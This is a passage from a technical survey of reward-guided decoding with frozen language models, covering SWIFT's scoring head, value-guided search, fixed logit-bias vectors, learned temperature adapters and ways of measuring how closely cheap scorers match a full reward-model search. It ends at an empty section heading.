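With Llama-3.1-8B, SWIFT needs about 270,000 multiplications per token, while an 8-billion-parameter reward model needs more than 7 billion. Guo and colleagues measured reductions of several orders of magnitude in the time and computation needed to score an answer. At 16-bit precision, the head takes up about half a megabyte, compared with about 15 gigabytes for the reward model.

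But the generator still has to write N answers. Removing a scorer as large as the generator cuts total computation by about half but reduces running time by much less, as with block selection in Controlled Decoding.

A more accurate scorer can reduce the amount of text generated, because it needs fewer answers to get the same result. On MATH, SWIFT with N = 4 beat every reward model with N = 64 for both Llama generators, but not for Ministral. For the Llama generators, that is a sixteenfold reduction in generated text. The reduction comes from the head's accuracy, so a reward model that ranked answers equally well would provide it too.

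The head adds this little computation only if it runs while the generator is writing. R can be computed from two running totals per answer, Σ g_t · r_t and Σ g_t, so the decoder can discard each token's hidden states after using them. Storing all of them for 64 answers of 1,024 tokens would take about 18 gigabytes. However, much of the software for fast generation doesn't return hidden states. The training code from aster2024 has an option to recover them by feeding the finished answers back through the generator. Doing this when scoring new answers would add a full trunk pass per token and cancel most of the saving in computation, but not the saving in memory.

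### Why ranking is easier than guiding tokens

A head that guides token choice has to predict how an unfinished text will turn out. SWIFT scores finished answers, and it appears to rely on final results and end markers, which don't exist yet when a decoder chooses early tokens. In one GSM8K problem, a 200-gigabyte download stops at 40 per cent for a 20-minute restart and then has to begin again from zero. Llama-3.1-8B didn't account for the lost progress and answered 100 minutes instead of 160. SWIFT scored the answer at −7.14, which corresponds to a probability of less than 0.1 per cent that it is correct. The largest contribution came from the marker that ends the answer, with g · r = −18.69, followed by the "100" in the final sum, with −10.55. Guo and colleagues show the same pattern in other examples, where final results and end markers tend to have the most extreme values.

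The head also scores the kind of text it was trained on. Best-of-N samples every candidate from the unmodified generator, so the text doesn't drift away from the training data as it can under token guidance. At worst, a bad score selects a poor answer that the generator would have written anyway, and the bound on the KL divergence of best-of-N applies to any scorer. However, a large N makes it more likely that the selected answer is one the scorer overrates, which is a form of over-optimisation.

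Only the order of the scores matters when ranking finished answers. Adding 5 to every score for a question, or doubling them all, doesn't change which answer is chosen. In token guidance, by contrast, doubling the scores has the same effect as doubling β. A ranking head can therefore be badly calibrated, or wrong about how hard a question is, and still pick the best answer.

### Reward or confidence

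A head trained on correctness might learn to recognise errors, or it might only detect how certain the generator was. A head that only detects certainty fails when the generator is sure of a wrong answer, and it can't be retrained to favour something unrelated to certainty, such as politeness. Guo and colleagues seem to favour the certainty explanation, since they justify their design by saying that hidden states reflect the model's certainty about its answer.

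A version of SWIFT trained on the generator's logits alone averaged 52.8 per cent on MATH, compared with 57.5 for the version trained on hidden states. The logits are a linear function of the final hidden state after normalisation, so the experiment mostly compares the last layer with all layers. A weighted sum of logits also can't compute the probability of the chosen token, because that requires the softmax. The gap therefore doesn't prove that hidden states contain more than confidence.

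In *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, Liang, Li and colleagues treat hidden states as a source of information separate from token probabilities, which they describe as often miscalibrated. They find measurable geometric differences between the hidden states of correct and incorrect solutions. Those differences could still reflect the model's certainty, encoded more accurately in the hidden states than in the token probabilities.

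Stronger evidence comes from tasks with no correct answer. *JudgeBreak* is a benchmark of 95 settings, including creative writing, summarisation and safety. Linear classifiers on the hidden states of Qwen3-32B ranked pairs of texts correctly in 78.1 per cent of cases on average, compared with 70.1 per cent for the best reward model or GPT-5.4 judge without extra tuning. Their advantage was uneven, as they came first in only 43 of the 95 settings. But certainty about an answer can hardly explain a preference between two stories, so hidden states can evidently support a reward in the ordinary sense. This doesn't establish what SWIFT's head learned from correctness labels.

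A direct test of whether the head has learned more than the generator's usual certainty would take questions where the generator's most common answer is wrong and check whether the head still ranks a rare correct answer first more often than chance. Another useful control would be to compare right and wrong answers with the same average token probability. Testing the head on new datasets is less informative. In the generalisation test that aster2024 describes, a head trained on 10,000 samples from one mathematics collection, DeepScaleR, ranks answers on MATH, GSM8K and AQuA-RAT. Success there could come from a general certainty signal or from a general ability to spot mathematical errors.

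### What a 1.5-billion-parameter value model adds

In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also left the generator frozen and used correctness as the reward, but they trained a separate value model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it on 2.5 million reasoning traces, the long working that a reasoning model writes before its answer. Training took a full day on 128 H100 processors. Each pass through the data covered about 36 billion tokens, compared with at most 49 million in SWIFT's 48,000 training answers per dataset.

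Wang and colleagues collected data to teach the model to evaluate unfinished answers. For each of about 45,000 mathematics problems, models of four sizes wrote 14 traces. The researchers cut each trace at four random points and had a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model finish the answer from each point. They labelled every token of the new ending by whether the final answer was correct, incorrect or missing because the text had reached its length limit. The model's predicted probability of "correct" serves as the value of a prefix.

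With a budget of N answers, the search keeps N/2 partial answers, extends each with two alternative blocks of 4,096 tokens, and uses the value model to choose which continuations to keep. With large budgets, it splits into several independent searches to keep the answers diverse. At the end, it adds up the values of the finished answers that give the same result and returns the result with the highest total. Three answers of "12" with values of 0.3 each would total 0.9 and beat one answer of "15" with a value of 0.8, although best-of-N would return "15".

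The table gives the average accuracy on four 2024 and 2025 mathematics competitions, with the same 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as the generator.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer | 19.4% |
| Majority vote among 256 answers | 39.7% |
| Vote weighted by the value model | 43.2% |
| Value-guided search | 45.7% |
| At least one of 256 answers correct | 63.9% |

Voting without any scorer provides 20.3 points of the 26.3-point improvement over a single answer. Weighting the votes by value adds 3.5 points, and choosing blocks during generation adds another 2.5. The standard deviations are between 1.0 and 1.4 points, so the size of the 2.5-point gain is uncertain. Together, these two uses of the value model close about a quarter of the gap between plain voting and a perfect choice among the 256 answers. Because voting alone accounts for most of the improvement here, the missing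 majority-vote baseline matters for SWIFT.

The preprint's abstract gives the 45.7 per cent figure for a budget of 64, but its results tables list it under 256. The abstract of the NeurIPS version omits both the figure and a claim to have matched OpenAI's o3-mini.

The specialised training did give the value model an advantage over other scorers. Two 7-billion-parameter models trained to judge individual steps of mathematical reasoning reached only 40.2 and 41.6 per cent in the same search. A conventional 1.5-billion-parameter reward model, trained on pairs of answers from the same data, reached 42.3 per cent. Choosing blocks at random and using the value model only for the final vote also did worse than the full search, so the values of unfinished answers are informative. Blocks shorter than 4,096 tokens lowered accuracy, which fits the pattern in Controlled Decoding.

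How the final answer is chosen seems to matter as much as the search. Weighted voting beat best-of-N at every budget, and the search brought no benefit when best-of-N made the final choice. SWIFT's σ(R) could also serve as a voting weight without extra computation.

Wang and colleagues estimate that the value model adds only 0.024 per cent to the computation when it is the same size as the generator. However, their calculation counts one token per block, whereas the value model has to process every token in a block to score it, which roughly doubles the computation. A comparison at equal computation would therefore compare the search with 256 answers to a vote among about 512. With a 14-billion-parameter generator, the value model adds only about 11 per cent.

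Value-guided search also helped less with a larger generator, beating majority voting by 5.9 points with a 7-billion-parameter model but by only 1.4 points with a 14-billion-parameter one. On one of the four competitions, the larger generator scored 59.6 per cent with the search and 67.0 per cent with voting. Wang and colleagues suspect that the larger generator's reasoning differs too much from the traces used to train the value model, and they recommend training new value models for more capable generators. SWIFT also needs a new head for each generator, but training one takes far less data and computation.

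Nobody has shown how much of the value model's advantage a head on a frozen model could keep. The value model began as a copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter generator, with a two-layer network in place of the output layer. Training the same network on the same traces with the trunk frozen would measure this directly. It would also test whether a head can still score answers from hidden states in traces of up to 16,384 tokens, since SWIFT's answers were limited to 1,024.

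## A fixed bias on the output and a learned choice of temperature

SWIFT's head has about 270,000 parameters, but it only ranks finished answers. Two studies used very small trained components to steer generation. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (Cohen, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) learns one number for each vocabulary token and adds it to that token's logit at every step, regardless of the prefix. *Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding* (Su, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to choose the sampling settings, either once per answer or at every token.

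Both groups kept the generator frozen and trained on task rewards, mainly whether the final answer was correct. Neither tried to imitate search guided by a reward model. Their results therefore show how much a tiny trained component can improve performance, but not how closely it could match reward-guided decoding.

### From the exact rule to a single vector

In the exact rule from the first section, let M(s, v) stand for the average of exp(β · r) over everything the generator might write after s and v. The ideal addition to the logit of token v is then log M(s, v). A fixed vector δ can replace it exactly if

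log M(s, v) = δ(v) + c(s)

for every token and every prefix that can occur. The term c(s) cancels in the softmax, as V does in ILQL, so prefixes may differ in how promising they are, but not in how much better one token is than another. If "so" deserves one point more than "but" after one prefix, it has to deserve exactly one point more after all of them.

This is the rank-one case from the RAD-Q section. Even a penalty on banned words meets the condition only approximately, because each token also changes the chance that a banned word comes later.

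Cohen and colleagues also prove a bound for vectors that meet the condition approximately. For rewards between 0 and R and answers of T tokens, the average reward rises by at least

(V/R) · (1 − exp(−βR)) − R · ε · √(T/8)

Here V is the average variance of the reward among the generator's answers to the same prompt. The error ε is an upper bound on the distance between the ideal correction and the fixed one at any prefix, measured across the whole vocabulary after removing c(s).

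The bound is too loose to guarantee much. With a reward of 0 or 1, V is at most 0.25, so the first term can't exceed 0.25. For answers of 1,024 tokens, the second term is 11.3 · ε, so the bound guarantees nothing unless ε is below about 0.022, which is a very small error for a vector with 128,000 entries.

### The inverse-propensity estimator

When the condition holds only roughly, a natural choice for δ(v) is the logarithm of M(s, v) averaged over prefixes. One could measure this average by inserting token v at random positions in the generator's answers and letting the generator finish each one, but repeating that for every token would take far too long. The estimator uses ordinary answers instead:

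1. The generator writes answers to the training prompts, and a program scores them.
2. The procedure picks random positions in each answer.
3. At each position, it looks up the token v that the generator wrote there and adds exp(β · r) / π(v | s) to that token's total.
4. It divides every total by n, the number of positions.

In one formula, with the sum running over the sampled positions that hold token v:

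M̂(v) = (1/n) · Σ exp(β · r) / π(v | s)

Dividing by π(v | s) corrects for the generator writing v more often after some prefixes than others. Suppose v has a probability of 0.5 after prefix A and 0.1 after prefix B, and it leads to a right answer with probability 0.4 after A and 0.8 after B. The average over the two prefixes is 0.6. In 100 visits to each prefix, v appears 50 times after A, with 20 right answers, and 10 times after B, with 8 right answers. Counting right answers gives 28/60, or 0.47, because most occurrences of v come after A. The estimator gives (20/0.5 + 8/0.1)/200, which is 0.6.

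For correctness, Cohen and colleagues set the reward to 0 for a right answer and minus infinity for a wrong one. This makes exp(β · r) equal to 1 or 0, so β has no effect, and M(s, v) becomes the probability that the answer will be right. (An infinite penalty also falls outside the assumptions of the bound.) The final vector is

δ(v) = log( α + M̂(v) ) − c

where c centres the vector at zero and α is a small constant that prevents the logarithm of zero. They chose α on validation data and used 0.052 for MATH.

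The estimator is correct on average but very noisy for rare tokens. Suppose a token has a probability of one in a billion after every prefix, and 30 per cent of answers containing it are right. Its true average is 0.3. In ten million positions, it has about a 1 per cent chance of appearing, so the estimate is nearly always 0. If it appears once, in a right answer, the estimate jumps to 100. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the tokens their vectors promote are such artefacts. These artefacts are mostly harmless because the generator still almost never writes the tokens.

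The opposite error may matter more. In a finite sample, tokens that are plausible in many places get higher estimates than tokens that are plausible in only a few, even if neither affects correctness. A useful control would give every answer the same reward and re-estimate the vector. The true correction would then be zero, so any improvement from that vector would have nothing to do with reward.

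### Results on mathematics and reasoning

The vector has 128,256 entries, one for each token in the vocabulary of the main generator, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A linear Q-style head on the same generator would have 4,096 times as many parameters. Decoding needs only one extra addition per vocabulary token at each step, and training needs neither gradients nor hidden states.

On the 5,000 MATH test problems, the vector raised accuracy from 30.3 to 33.1 per cent. The 95 per cent intervals are about 1.3 points either way, so the gain is probably real. Cohen and colleagues report a smaller gain on GSM8K. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, accuracy rose from 22.2 to 28.9 per cent. The test had only 45 questions, so the number of right answers rose from 10 to 13, and random guessing would get about 11.

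They also tried a version in which tokens with similar spellings or meanings share a value, leaving only 32 numbers to learn. Its accuracy stayed close to the unguided generator's. Fine-tuning with LoRA adapters and reinforcement learning, which trains about ten million parameters, did better than the full vector. On GPQA, it got 14 questions right.

The starting accuracy on MATH is low. In the SWIFT experiments, the same generator solved 47.2 per cent of a 500-problem test set with one answer per problem. Differences in prompts and answer extraction probably explain much of the gap between the two results, which is six times the vector's gain. Cohen and colleagues present the vector partly as an alternative to prompt optimisation, but they didn't compare it with a better prompt.

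The tokens the vector promotes also suggest that it mostly improves the form of the answers. Of the 5,739 different tokens in the guided answers, 137 became more likely on average where they appeared and 5,602 became less likely. The most strongly promoted tokens include the end-of-text marker and the word "Problem", which the decoding software treats as a signal to stop. Words such as "Question", "Examples" and "Lesson", which often begin a new exercise or imitation web page after the answer, became much less likely. A generator that keeps writing after the answer in this way can gain from a fixed vector without getting better at mathematics.

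A second experiment rewarded short answers. The table gives the average number of tokens on MATH.

| Generator | Unguided | Fixed vector | Fine-tuned with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 316 | 299 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 941 | 864 | 466 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,018 | 1,018 | 276 |

Nearly all of Qwen's answers, and probably many of Llama's, ran until the software cut them off at the 1,024-token limit. The fixed vector shortened Llama's answers by only 8 per cent and had no real effect on Qwen's. The right moment to stop depends on whether the answer is complete, but a fixed vector doesn't change with the answer. If it raises the end marker enough to stop a rambling answer, it may also end a good one halfway through. Cohen and colleagues found that stronger settings eventually lowered accuracy for this reason.

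The method needs little access to the generator. OpenAI's API lets users add a bias between −100 and 100 to chosen tokens, but estimating the vector also requires the probability of each token the generator wrote. Hiranandani, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models* that many commercial models don't give access to token logits, so the method may not work everywhere that offers the bias control. All the experiments here used open-weight models.

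### A token that is right once and wrong once

Suppose a generator is asked whether 7 is prime and whether 9 is prime, and answers each question "Yes" or "No". The ideal correction raises the probability of "Yes" for 7 and lowers it for 9, but a fixed vector shifts the odds by the same factor both times. If the generator gives "Yes" a probability of 0.5 for both questions, every fixed vector leaves the expected accuracy at 50 per cent. Even a simple Q-style head could get both right if the hidden state distinguishes the two cases.

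A fixed vector can still help if the generator's probabilities already carry some information about the answer, because the vector can correct a general bias towards "Yes". Suppose the generator gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8 for 7 and 0.6 for 9, so greedy decoding says "Yes" to both. Lowering the logit of "Yes" by 1 changes the probabilities to about 0.60 and 0.36, and greedy decoding then correctly answers "Yes" for 7 and "No" for 9.

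However, the inverse-propensity estimator would not find this vector. Each word is correct after one question and incorrect after the other, so both average 0.5 and get the same bias. The estimator gives the ideal vector when the condition above holds, but otherwise a different fixed vector may produce a higher reward. Cohen and colleagues' results are therefore not an upper limit on what a fixed vector can do.

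### Learning when to sample

In Su and colleagues' method, the trained part takes the prefix as input but has much less control over the output, because it sets only the temperature. Temperature divides all the logits by the same number, so it never changes the order of the candidates. If one token leads another by one logit, its odds are 7.4 to 1 at a temperature of 0.5 and 2.2 to 1 at 1.25. Choosing the temperature is like doing reward-guided decoding with the generator's own log-probability as the reward and a new β at each step, where β is negative for temperatures above 1.

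Most of the experiments used a frozen Qwen3-4B. The simpler adapter chooses one set of sampling settings for the whole answer. It reads a vector that the generator computes from the prompt, and some versions also receive the maximum number of answers to sample. Su and colleagues chose its six options from 180 combinations of temperature and rules for cutting off unlikely tokens, aiming to maximize the number of validation problems that at least one of the six solved.

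The token-level adapter is a three-layer head on the generator's last hidden state. At each token, it chooses between greedy decoding and temperatures of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.25. One version also receives the number of tokens left before the length limit.

The training method is REINFORCE, a basic form of reinforcement learning. The adapter samples its choices, the generator finishes the answer, and a program checks the result. Training then moves the adapter's weights in the direction

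(r − b) · Σ_t ∇ log ρ(a_t | h_t)

where ρ is the adapter's probability of choosing setting a_t at hidden state h_t, and b is a baseline reward. Choices in answers that did better than the baseline become more likely, and choices in worse answers become less likely. An extra term encourages the adapter to keep trying different settings.

One reward for thousands of choices is a very noisy signal. Su and colleagues couldn't train the token-level adapter reliably until they removed prompts with very sparse or noisy rewards and ignored positions where the generator gave one token a probability above 0.95. At those positions, the temperature hardly affects which token comes next.

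Choosing settings once per answer brought modest gains. With a mix of direct and step-by-step prompts, accuracy on MATH rose from 72.1 per cent with the best fixed settings to 74.2 per cent. On CodeContests, a set of programming problems, it rose from 14.0 to 19.7 per cent. The 95 per cent intervals are about 1.2 points either way for MATH and nearly 3 for CodeContests.

Choosing at every token had a much larger effect on MATH. Where the table gives two figures, they are for two prompt settings.

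| Policy | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding throughout | 71.3% and 72.1% |
| Adapter that sees only entropy | 72.0% (validation reward) |
| Adapter that sees the hidden state | 78.0% and 78.0% |
| Adapter that sees the hidden state and remaining tokens | 80.8% and 82.3% |

Entropy measures how evenly the generator spreads its probability over the next tokens. An adapter given only this number can learn a rule such as "sample when the generator is uncertain", but it did no better than greedy decoding. The full adapter tended to keep more randomness at high-entropy tokens, yet Su and colleagues found no simple rule that explained its choices. The hidden state must therefore contain something useful that entropy leaves out. The entropy-only adapter apparently didn't receive the remaining budget either, so the fairest estimate of the hidden state's contribution is about 6 points,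 not 10.

The size of the token-level gain is surprising. With the best fixed settings, at least one of eight sampled answers was right for only 77.1 per cent of MATH problems. The token-level adapter did better with a single answer, even though it can't reorder the generator's candidates and chooses greedy decoding most of the time. Such a gain is possible, because a policy that varies the temperature can favour paths that fixed settings rarely sample. But the result needs independent replication, preferably with other generators, before anyone relies on it.

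### How much the trained part needs to know about the prefix

A fixed vector improved accuracy on mathematics by about 3 points, so some of the gain does not require a trained component that depends on the prefix. The generator's own logits still depend on the prefix, so the vector only has to correct errors that recur across many prefixes. Such errors include mistakes in stopping and formatting, but not choosing the wrong theorem.

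Where trained parameters act matters more than how many there are. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one fixed vector for each layer of a frozen model, and matched the accuracy of fully tuned models on mathematics. For an 8-billion-parameter model, these vectors added about 0.0016 per cent to the parameter count, or roughly 128,000 numbers, almost exactly as many as in Cohen and colleagues' vector. But later layers combine a vector added inside the model with the prefix, so its effect on the logits can differ from one prefix to the next, whereas a vector added directly to the logits changes them by the same amount for every prefix.

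The correction may also matter more at some positions than others. *Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Prefix Optimization* describes methods that optimise only the first few tokens of a solution (for example, 32) and let the original model write the rest. These methods significantly improved accuracy on mathematics, which suggests that reinforcement learning helps partly by getting the model to choose a better approach at the start. A scoring head might then be worth running only for the opening of an answer.

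None of these experiments measures how much of a reward model's guidance a fixed vector could reproduce. Cohen and colleagues' estimator works with any reward, so an engineer could replace correctness with a reward model's scores and compare the resulting vector with a Q-style head and full guidance on the same generator. The vector might work fairly well for toxicity, but for helpfulness it would probably capture little beyond length, tone and formatting.

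## How closeness to the full search is measured

The experiments covered so far measure success with metrics such as toxic rate, win rate and test accuracy. These can show that a trained component improved the text, but they rarely show whether it made the choices that a full search with the reward model would have made.

| Design | Frozen | Trained | Reward signal | Unit chosen | Measures reported |
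|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIRECTOR | Nothing (trunk and output layer in a side experiment) | Trunk and both heads (classifier head only in the side experiment) | Human or automatic labels | Token | Share of acceptable responses, repetition, word overlap, human ratings, time |
| ILQL | Generator | Second transformer with Q and V heads | Task outcomes, filter or classifier scores | Token | Task reward, word overlap, human ratings, time |
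| Controlled Decoding | Generator | Separate prefix scorer | Reward model, or answer length | Token or block | Reward and win rate against KL divergence, accuracy on answer pairs |
| Value Augmented Sampling | Generator | Adapters and head of a second model | Reward model | Token | Reward, win rate, error on held-out prefixes |
| Controlled Decoding with a hidden-state head (2026) | Generator | Value head | Reward model | Token | Reward, win-or-tie rate |
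| RAD-Q | Generator | Separate small model, except embeddings | RAD's scores, or human ratings | Token | Toxicity or positivity, fluency, diversity, rank, time |
| FaRMA, GenARM | Generator | Separate reward model | Preference labels | Token | Reward (FaRMA), win rate, time |
| RE-Control, Pref-CTRL | Generator | Value network | Reward model (Pref-CTRL adds preference labels) | Hidden state | Reward, win rate; for RE-Control also diversity, coherence, time |
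| SWIFT | Generator | Linear head | Correctness | Whole answer | Accuracy, scoring cost |
| Value-guided search | Generator | Separate value model | Correctness | Block, then final answer | Accuracy |
| Fixed logit bias | Generator | One number per token | Correctness or brevity | Token | Accuracy, length |
| Temperature adapter | Generator | Small network | Correctness | Temperature, per answer or token | Accuracy |

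Many of these designs were trained on labels, preferences or correct answers, so they had no teacher to imitate. Testing how closely a design matches its teacher is meaningful mainly for the rows where a reward model or RAD supplied the training scores. Of those, only the 2026 value head, RE-Control and Pref-CTRL take the frozen generator's own hidden states as input.

### Four levels of agreement

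A head can agree with its teacher at four levels:

- Scores: the head gives each candidate about the same number as the teacher does.
- Ranking: the head puts the candidates in the same order.
- Next-token distributions: after guidance, each token has about the same probability.
- Finished texts: the answers are equally good on average.

A head that matched every score exactly at every prefix would pass at all four levels, but one that matched only approximately might not, as the three-token example from the first section shows. The generator's probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the teacher's scores are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1, and β is 2. The last column gives the KL divergence of the teacher's distribution from the head's.

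| Scorer | Scores | Mean squared error | Same order? | New probabilities | Nats from teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.2, 0.9, 0.1 | – | – | 0.27, 0.65, 0.09 | – |
| Head A | 0.7, 1.4, 0.6 | 0.25 | Yes | 0.27, 0.65, 0.09 | 0 |
| Head B | 0.3, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.02 | Yes | 0.38, 0.50, 0.12 | 0.043 |
| Head C | 0.15, 0.9, 0.16 | 0.002 | No | 0.24, 0.66, 0.10 | 0.002 |

Head A adds 0.5 to every score, which gives it by far the largest error, but the constant cancels in the softmax, so decoding doesn't change. Head B has a much smaller error and keeps the teacher's order, but it gives the best token a probability of only 0.50. Its distance of 0.043 nats is about a sixth of the distance the teacher moves the generator. Head C reverses the order of the two weaker tokens but still decodes almost exactly like the teacher.

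A better measure of score error follows from the softmax. Let e(v) be the head's score for token v minus the teacher's. For small errors,

KL ≈ (β²/2) · variance of e

where the variance weights each token by its probability under the teacher's guidance. For head B the variance is 0.0206, so the formula gives 0.041 nats, close to the exact 0.043.

The formula also shows that the effect of a score error depends on β, the guidance strength. RAD often runs at β = 100, where β²/2 is 5,000. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.01, the two distributions are about half a nat apart at every token. Doubling β roughly quadruples the distance, so a head that copies its teacher well under weak guidance may copy it badly when guidance is strong.

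Small distances at each token don't guarantee equally good texts either. KL divergence adds up along the answer, so 0.043 nats per token comes to 5.5 nats over 128 tokens. A low average can also hide a large difference at one decisive token. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens and begins with "Yes" or "No". The teacher gives the right word a probability of 0.9, the head gives it 0.5, and the two agree on everything after that. The distance is 0.37 nats at the first token but only 0.004 per token on average, less than a tenth of head B's. The head still gets the answer right only half the time, compared with nine times in ten for the teacher.

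Even if a head and its teacher produce equally good texts, the head may not be an exact copy. In the sentiment test, the distilled RAD-Q student had a better trade-off than its teacher, RAD, so it can't have copied RAD exactly.

### Reward against KL divergence

Mudgal and colleagues plotted each method's reward or win rate against its KL divergence from the generator. At a given divergence, the method with the higher reward or win rate is better. They traced each method's curve by varying the guidance strength for token-level decoding, the number of samples for best-of-N and block selection, and the penalty on drift for the fine-tuned models. Each point for a fine-tuned model requires a new training run. They focused on divergences below 10 nats because earlier research had found significant overfitting beyond that.

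Such a plot contains more information about closeness to the ideal than it may seem to. Rearranging the proof in the first section gives, for any decoder q and the ideal target p,

KL(q ‖ p) = log Z + KL(q ‖ π) − β · E_q[ r ]

The first term is the same for every decoder, and the last two depend only on the decoder's position on the plot if the vertical axis shows the raw reward. Which method better approximates the target therefore depends on the β that defines it. Suppose one method earns an average reward of 1.0 at 2 nats and another earns 1.2 at 3 nats. The second method is closer to the target by 1 nat at β = 10, but the first is closer by 0.6 nats at β = 2.

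Best-of-N is harder to place on the plot because its output probabilities are difficult to compute. Researchers usually place it at the upper bound from the first section, log N − (N − 1)/N. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, write the best-of-N distribution in a form that makes the bound easy to derive:

1. Replace each answer's reward by u, the share of the generator's answers that score lower. For ordinary samples, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1.
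2. The best of N samples has density N · u^(N−1) instead. This is also the factor by which selection multiplies the answer's original probability.
3. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that factor, log N + (N − 1) · (average of log u).
4. Under the new density, the average of log u is −1/N, which gives log N − (N − 1)/N.

The result is about 1.8 nats for N = 16 and 3.9 for N = 128. The derivation assumes that no two answers tie. If the generator can write only two answers, each with probability 0.5, best-of-16 nearly always returns the better one. The true divergence is then log 2, or 0.69 nats, rather than 1.8. Plots that use the bound can therefore make best-of-N look worse than it is on tasks with few plausible answers, because they place it too far to the right.

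Gui and colleagues also show that best-of-N beats a random answer from the generator with probability N/(N + 1), which is 94 per cent for N = 16. No decoder with the same divergence can do more than 1 percentage point better. Best-of-16 has a divergence of about 1.8 nats, so a decoder at that divergence that wins 80 per cent of the time is about 14 points short of the maximum. This comparison is valid only if the reward model that defines the target is also used to determine wins, so it doesn't cover the plots where Mudgal and colleagues used a separate judge.

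Both formulas give the same result whatever criterion the scorer uses to rank answers. Even if a scorer ranked answers alphabetically, the ones it selected would win 94 per cent of comparisons under its own scores. Testing a low-compute ranking head therefore requires selecting answers with the head and scoring them with the teacher.

Gui and colleagues warn that KL divergence, plotted on the horizontal axis, is hard to estimate from a limited number of answers, and that models with similar estimates can behave very differently. In their experiments, answer length varied widely without a matching change in the estimated divergence.

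### Bounding the distance to the ideal target

The plot can show which of two decoders is closer to p, but computing the actual distance also requires log Z. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) give a way to bound log Z in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. They keep the generator fixed and write φ for the factor that reweights a finished answer, which is exp(β · r) in the usual objective. They then train a "twist function" ψ to estimate the average of φ over the generator's possible continuations of a prefix. The exact rule from the first section uses the same average, so ψ is a value function for that rule.

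The sampling procedure works as follows:

1. It keeps K unfinished answers and adds a token v to each, drawn from a proposal distribution q. The proposal can be the generator itself or the generator reweighted by ψ.
2. It gives each answer the weight [ π(v | s) / q(v | s) ] · [ ψ(s, v) / ψ(s) ].
3. It redraws K answers from the current set in proportion to their weights, so promising answers multiply and poor ones disappear.
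4. At the last token it uses the real φ in place of ψ(s, v), which corrects for errors in the learned function.

Multiplying the average weights from all the steps gives an estimate of Z that is correct on average, even if ψ is poor. The logarithm of that estimate averages at most log Z, which gives a lower bound. For an upper bound, Zhao and colleagues include one exact sample from the target among the K answers and keep it through every redraw. The average logarithm is then at least log Z.

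The simplest case has K = 1 and uses the generator as the proposal. Suppose half of its answers have φ = 1 and half have φ = 3. Then Z = 2 and log Z = 0.693. Averaging log φ over the generator's answers gives the lower bound, 0.549. The target contains the φ = 3 answers three times as often as the others, so averaging over its answers gives the upper bound, 0.824. The lower bound is 0.144 below log Z, which equals KL(p ‖ π), and the upper bound is 0.131 above it, which equals KL(π ‖ p). As K grows, both bounds approach log Z, and the gap between them is an upper limit on the sum of the two KL divergences between the distribution of returned answers and the target.

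Given a tight estimate of log Z, the distance to the target can be estimated for any decoder whose token probabilities are computable, including one guided by a head. Zhao and colleagues measured it for toxic stories from a small story-writing model and for one-star reviews from GPT-2 Medium. The first three rows of the table show token-level guidance with twist functions trained in different ways, and the last row shows a fine-tuned model. Contrastive training raises ψ on samples from the target and lowers it on samples from the current approximation.

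| Method | Stories, KL(q ‖ p) | Stories, KL(p ‖ q) | Reviews, KL(q ‖ p) | Reviews, KL(p ‖ q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive training | 1.11 | 1.07 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Soft Q-learning | 1.52 | 1.42 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| FUDGE's loss | 3.24 | 2.00 | 1.01 | 0.77 |
| PPO | 0.98 | 1.32 | 1.04 | 0.87 |

KL(q ‖ p) is high when a decoder writes text the target would rarely contain, and KL(p ‖ q) is high when it misses kinds of text the target does contain. On the stories, PPO comes closest by the first measure but not the second. This suggests that it covers less of the target's variety, which can't be seen from an average reward.

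Zhao and colleagues point out that always taking the highest-scoring continuation misses the target distribution even if the value function ψ is perfect. Block selection in Controlled Decoding uses this rule, so part of its distance from p comes from the rule and would remain even with a more accurate scorer.

The main obstacle is getting an exact sample from the target. When φ is a probability, sampling answers from the generator and keeping each with probability φ gives exact samples. For stories that a classifier rated more than 99 per cent likely to be toxic, this could take hundreds of thousands of attempts. For a target with β = 10, no exact samples were available. The lower bound on log Z doesn't need an exact sample, but inserting it into the formula for KL(q ‖ p) gives only a minimum distance, which can prove that a head is far from the target but not that it is close.

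### Judges, fluency and diversity

Most of the cases rely on a judge model at some point, partly because a reward model is an imperfect proxy. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) studies best-of-N with this problem in mind. A head that copied the reward model perfectly would also copy its mistakes. But a judge measures the quality of finished texts, not how closely the head imitates the full search. For example, if the head and the full search each beat the unguided generator 70 per cent of the time, they may not be winning on the same prompts.

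Comparing the head's answers directly with the full search's is more informative, and a win rate near 50 per cent would mean equal quality. But with 300 prompts, a measured win rate of 50 per cent is compatible with a true rate of about 44 to 56 per cent. Narrowing that range to 2 points either way takes about 2,400 comparisons. The choice of judge also matters, as Pref-CTRL's results showed.

Measures of fluency can disagree. Troshin and colleagues used perplexity and MAUVE, a score close to 1 when two collections of text have similar distributions. Their reference texts came from the unguided generator, so MAUVE measures how close the guided text stays to unguided text. At β = 300 with 20 candidates, RAD has better perplexity than the student distilled from it, but the student has the better MAUVE score, 0.75 compared with 0.69.

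Counts of distinct phrases are less sensitive than perplexity. Going from β = 10 to β = 300 more than doubled the student's perplexity, but the share of distinct two-word sequences fell only from 0.81 to 0.75. These counts detect repetition, but they can miss strange text because it can be very diverse. They also measure each method separately, so two decoders with similar diversity can still write different texts.

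### Tests of imitation

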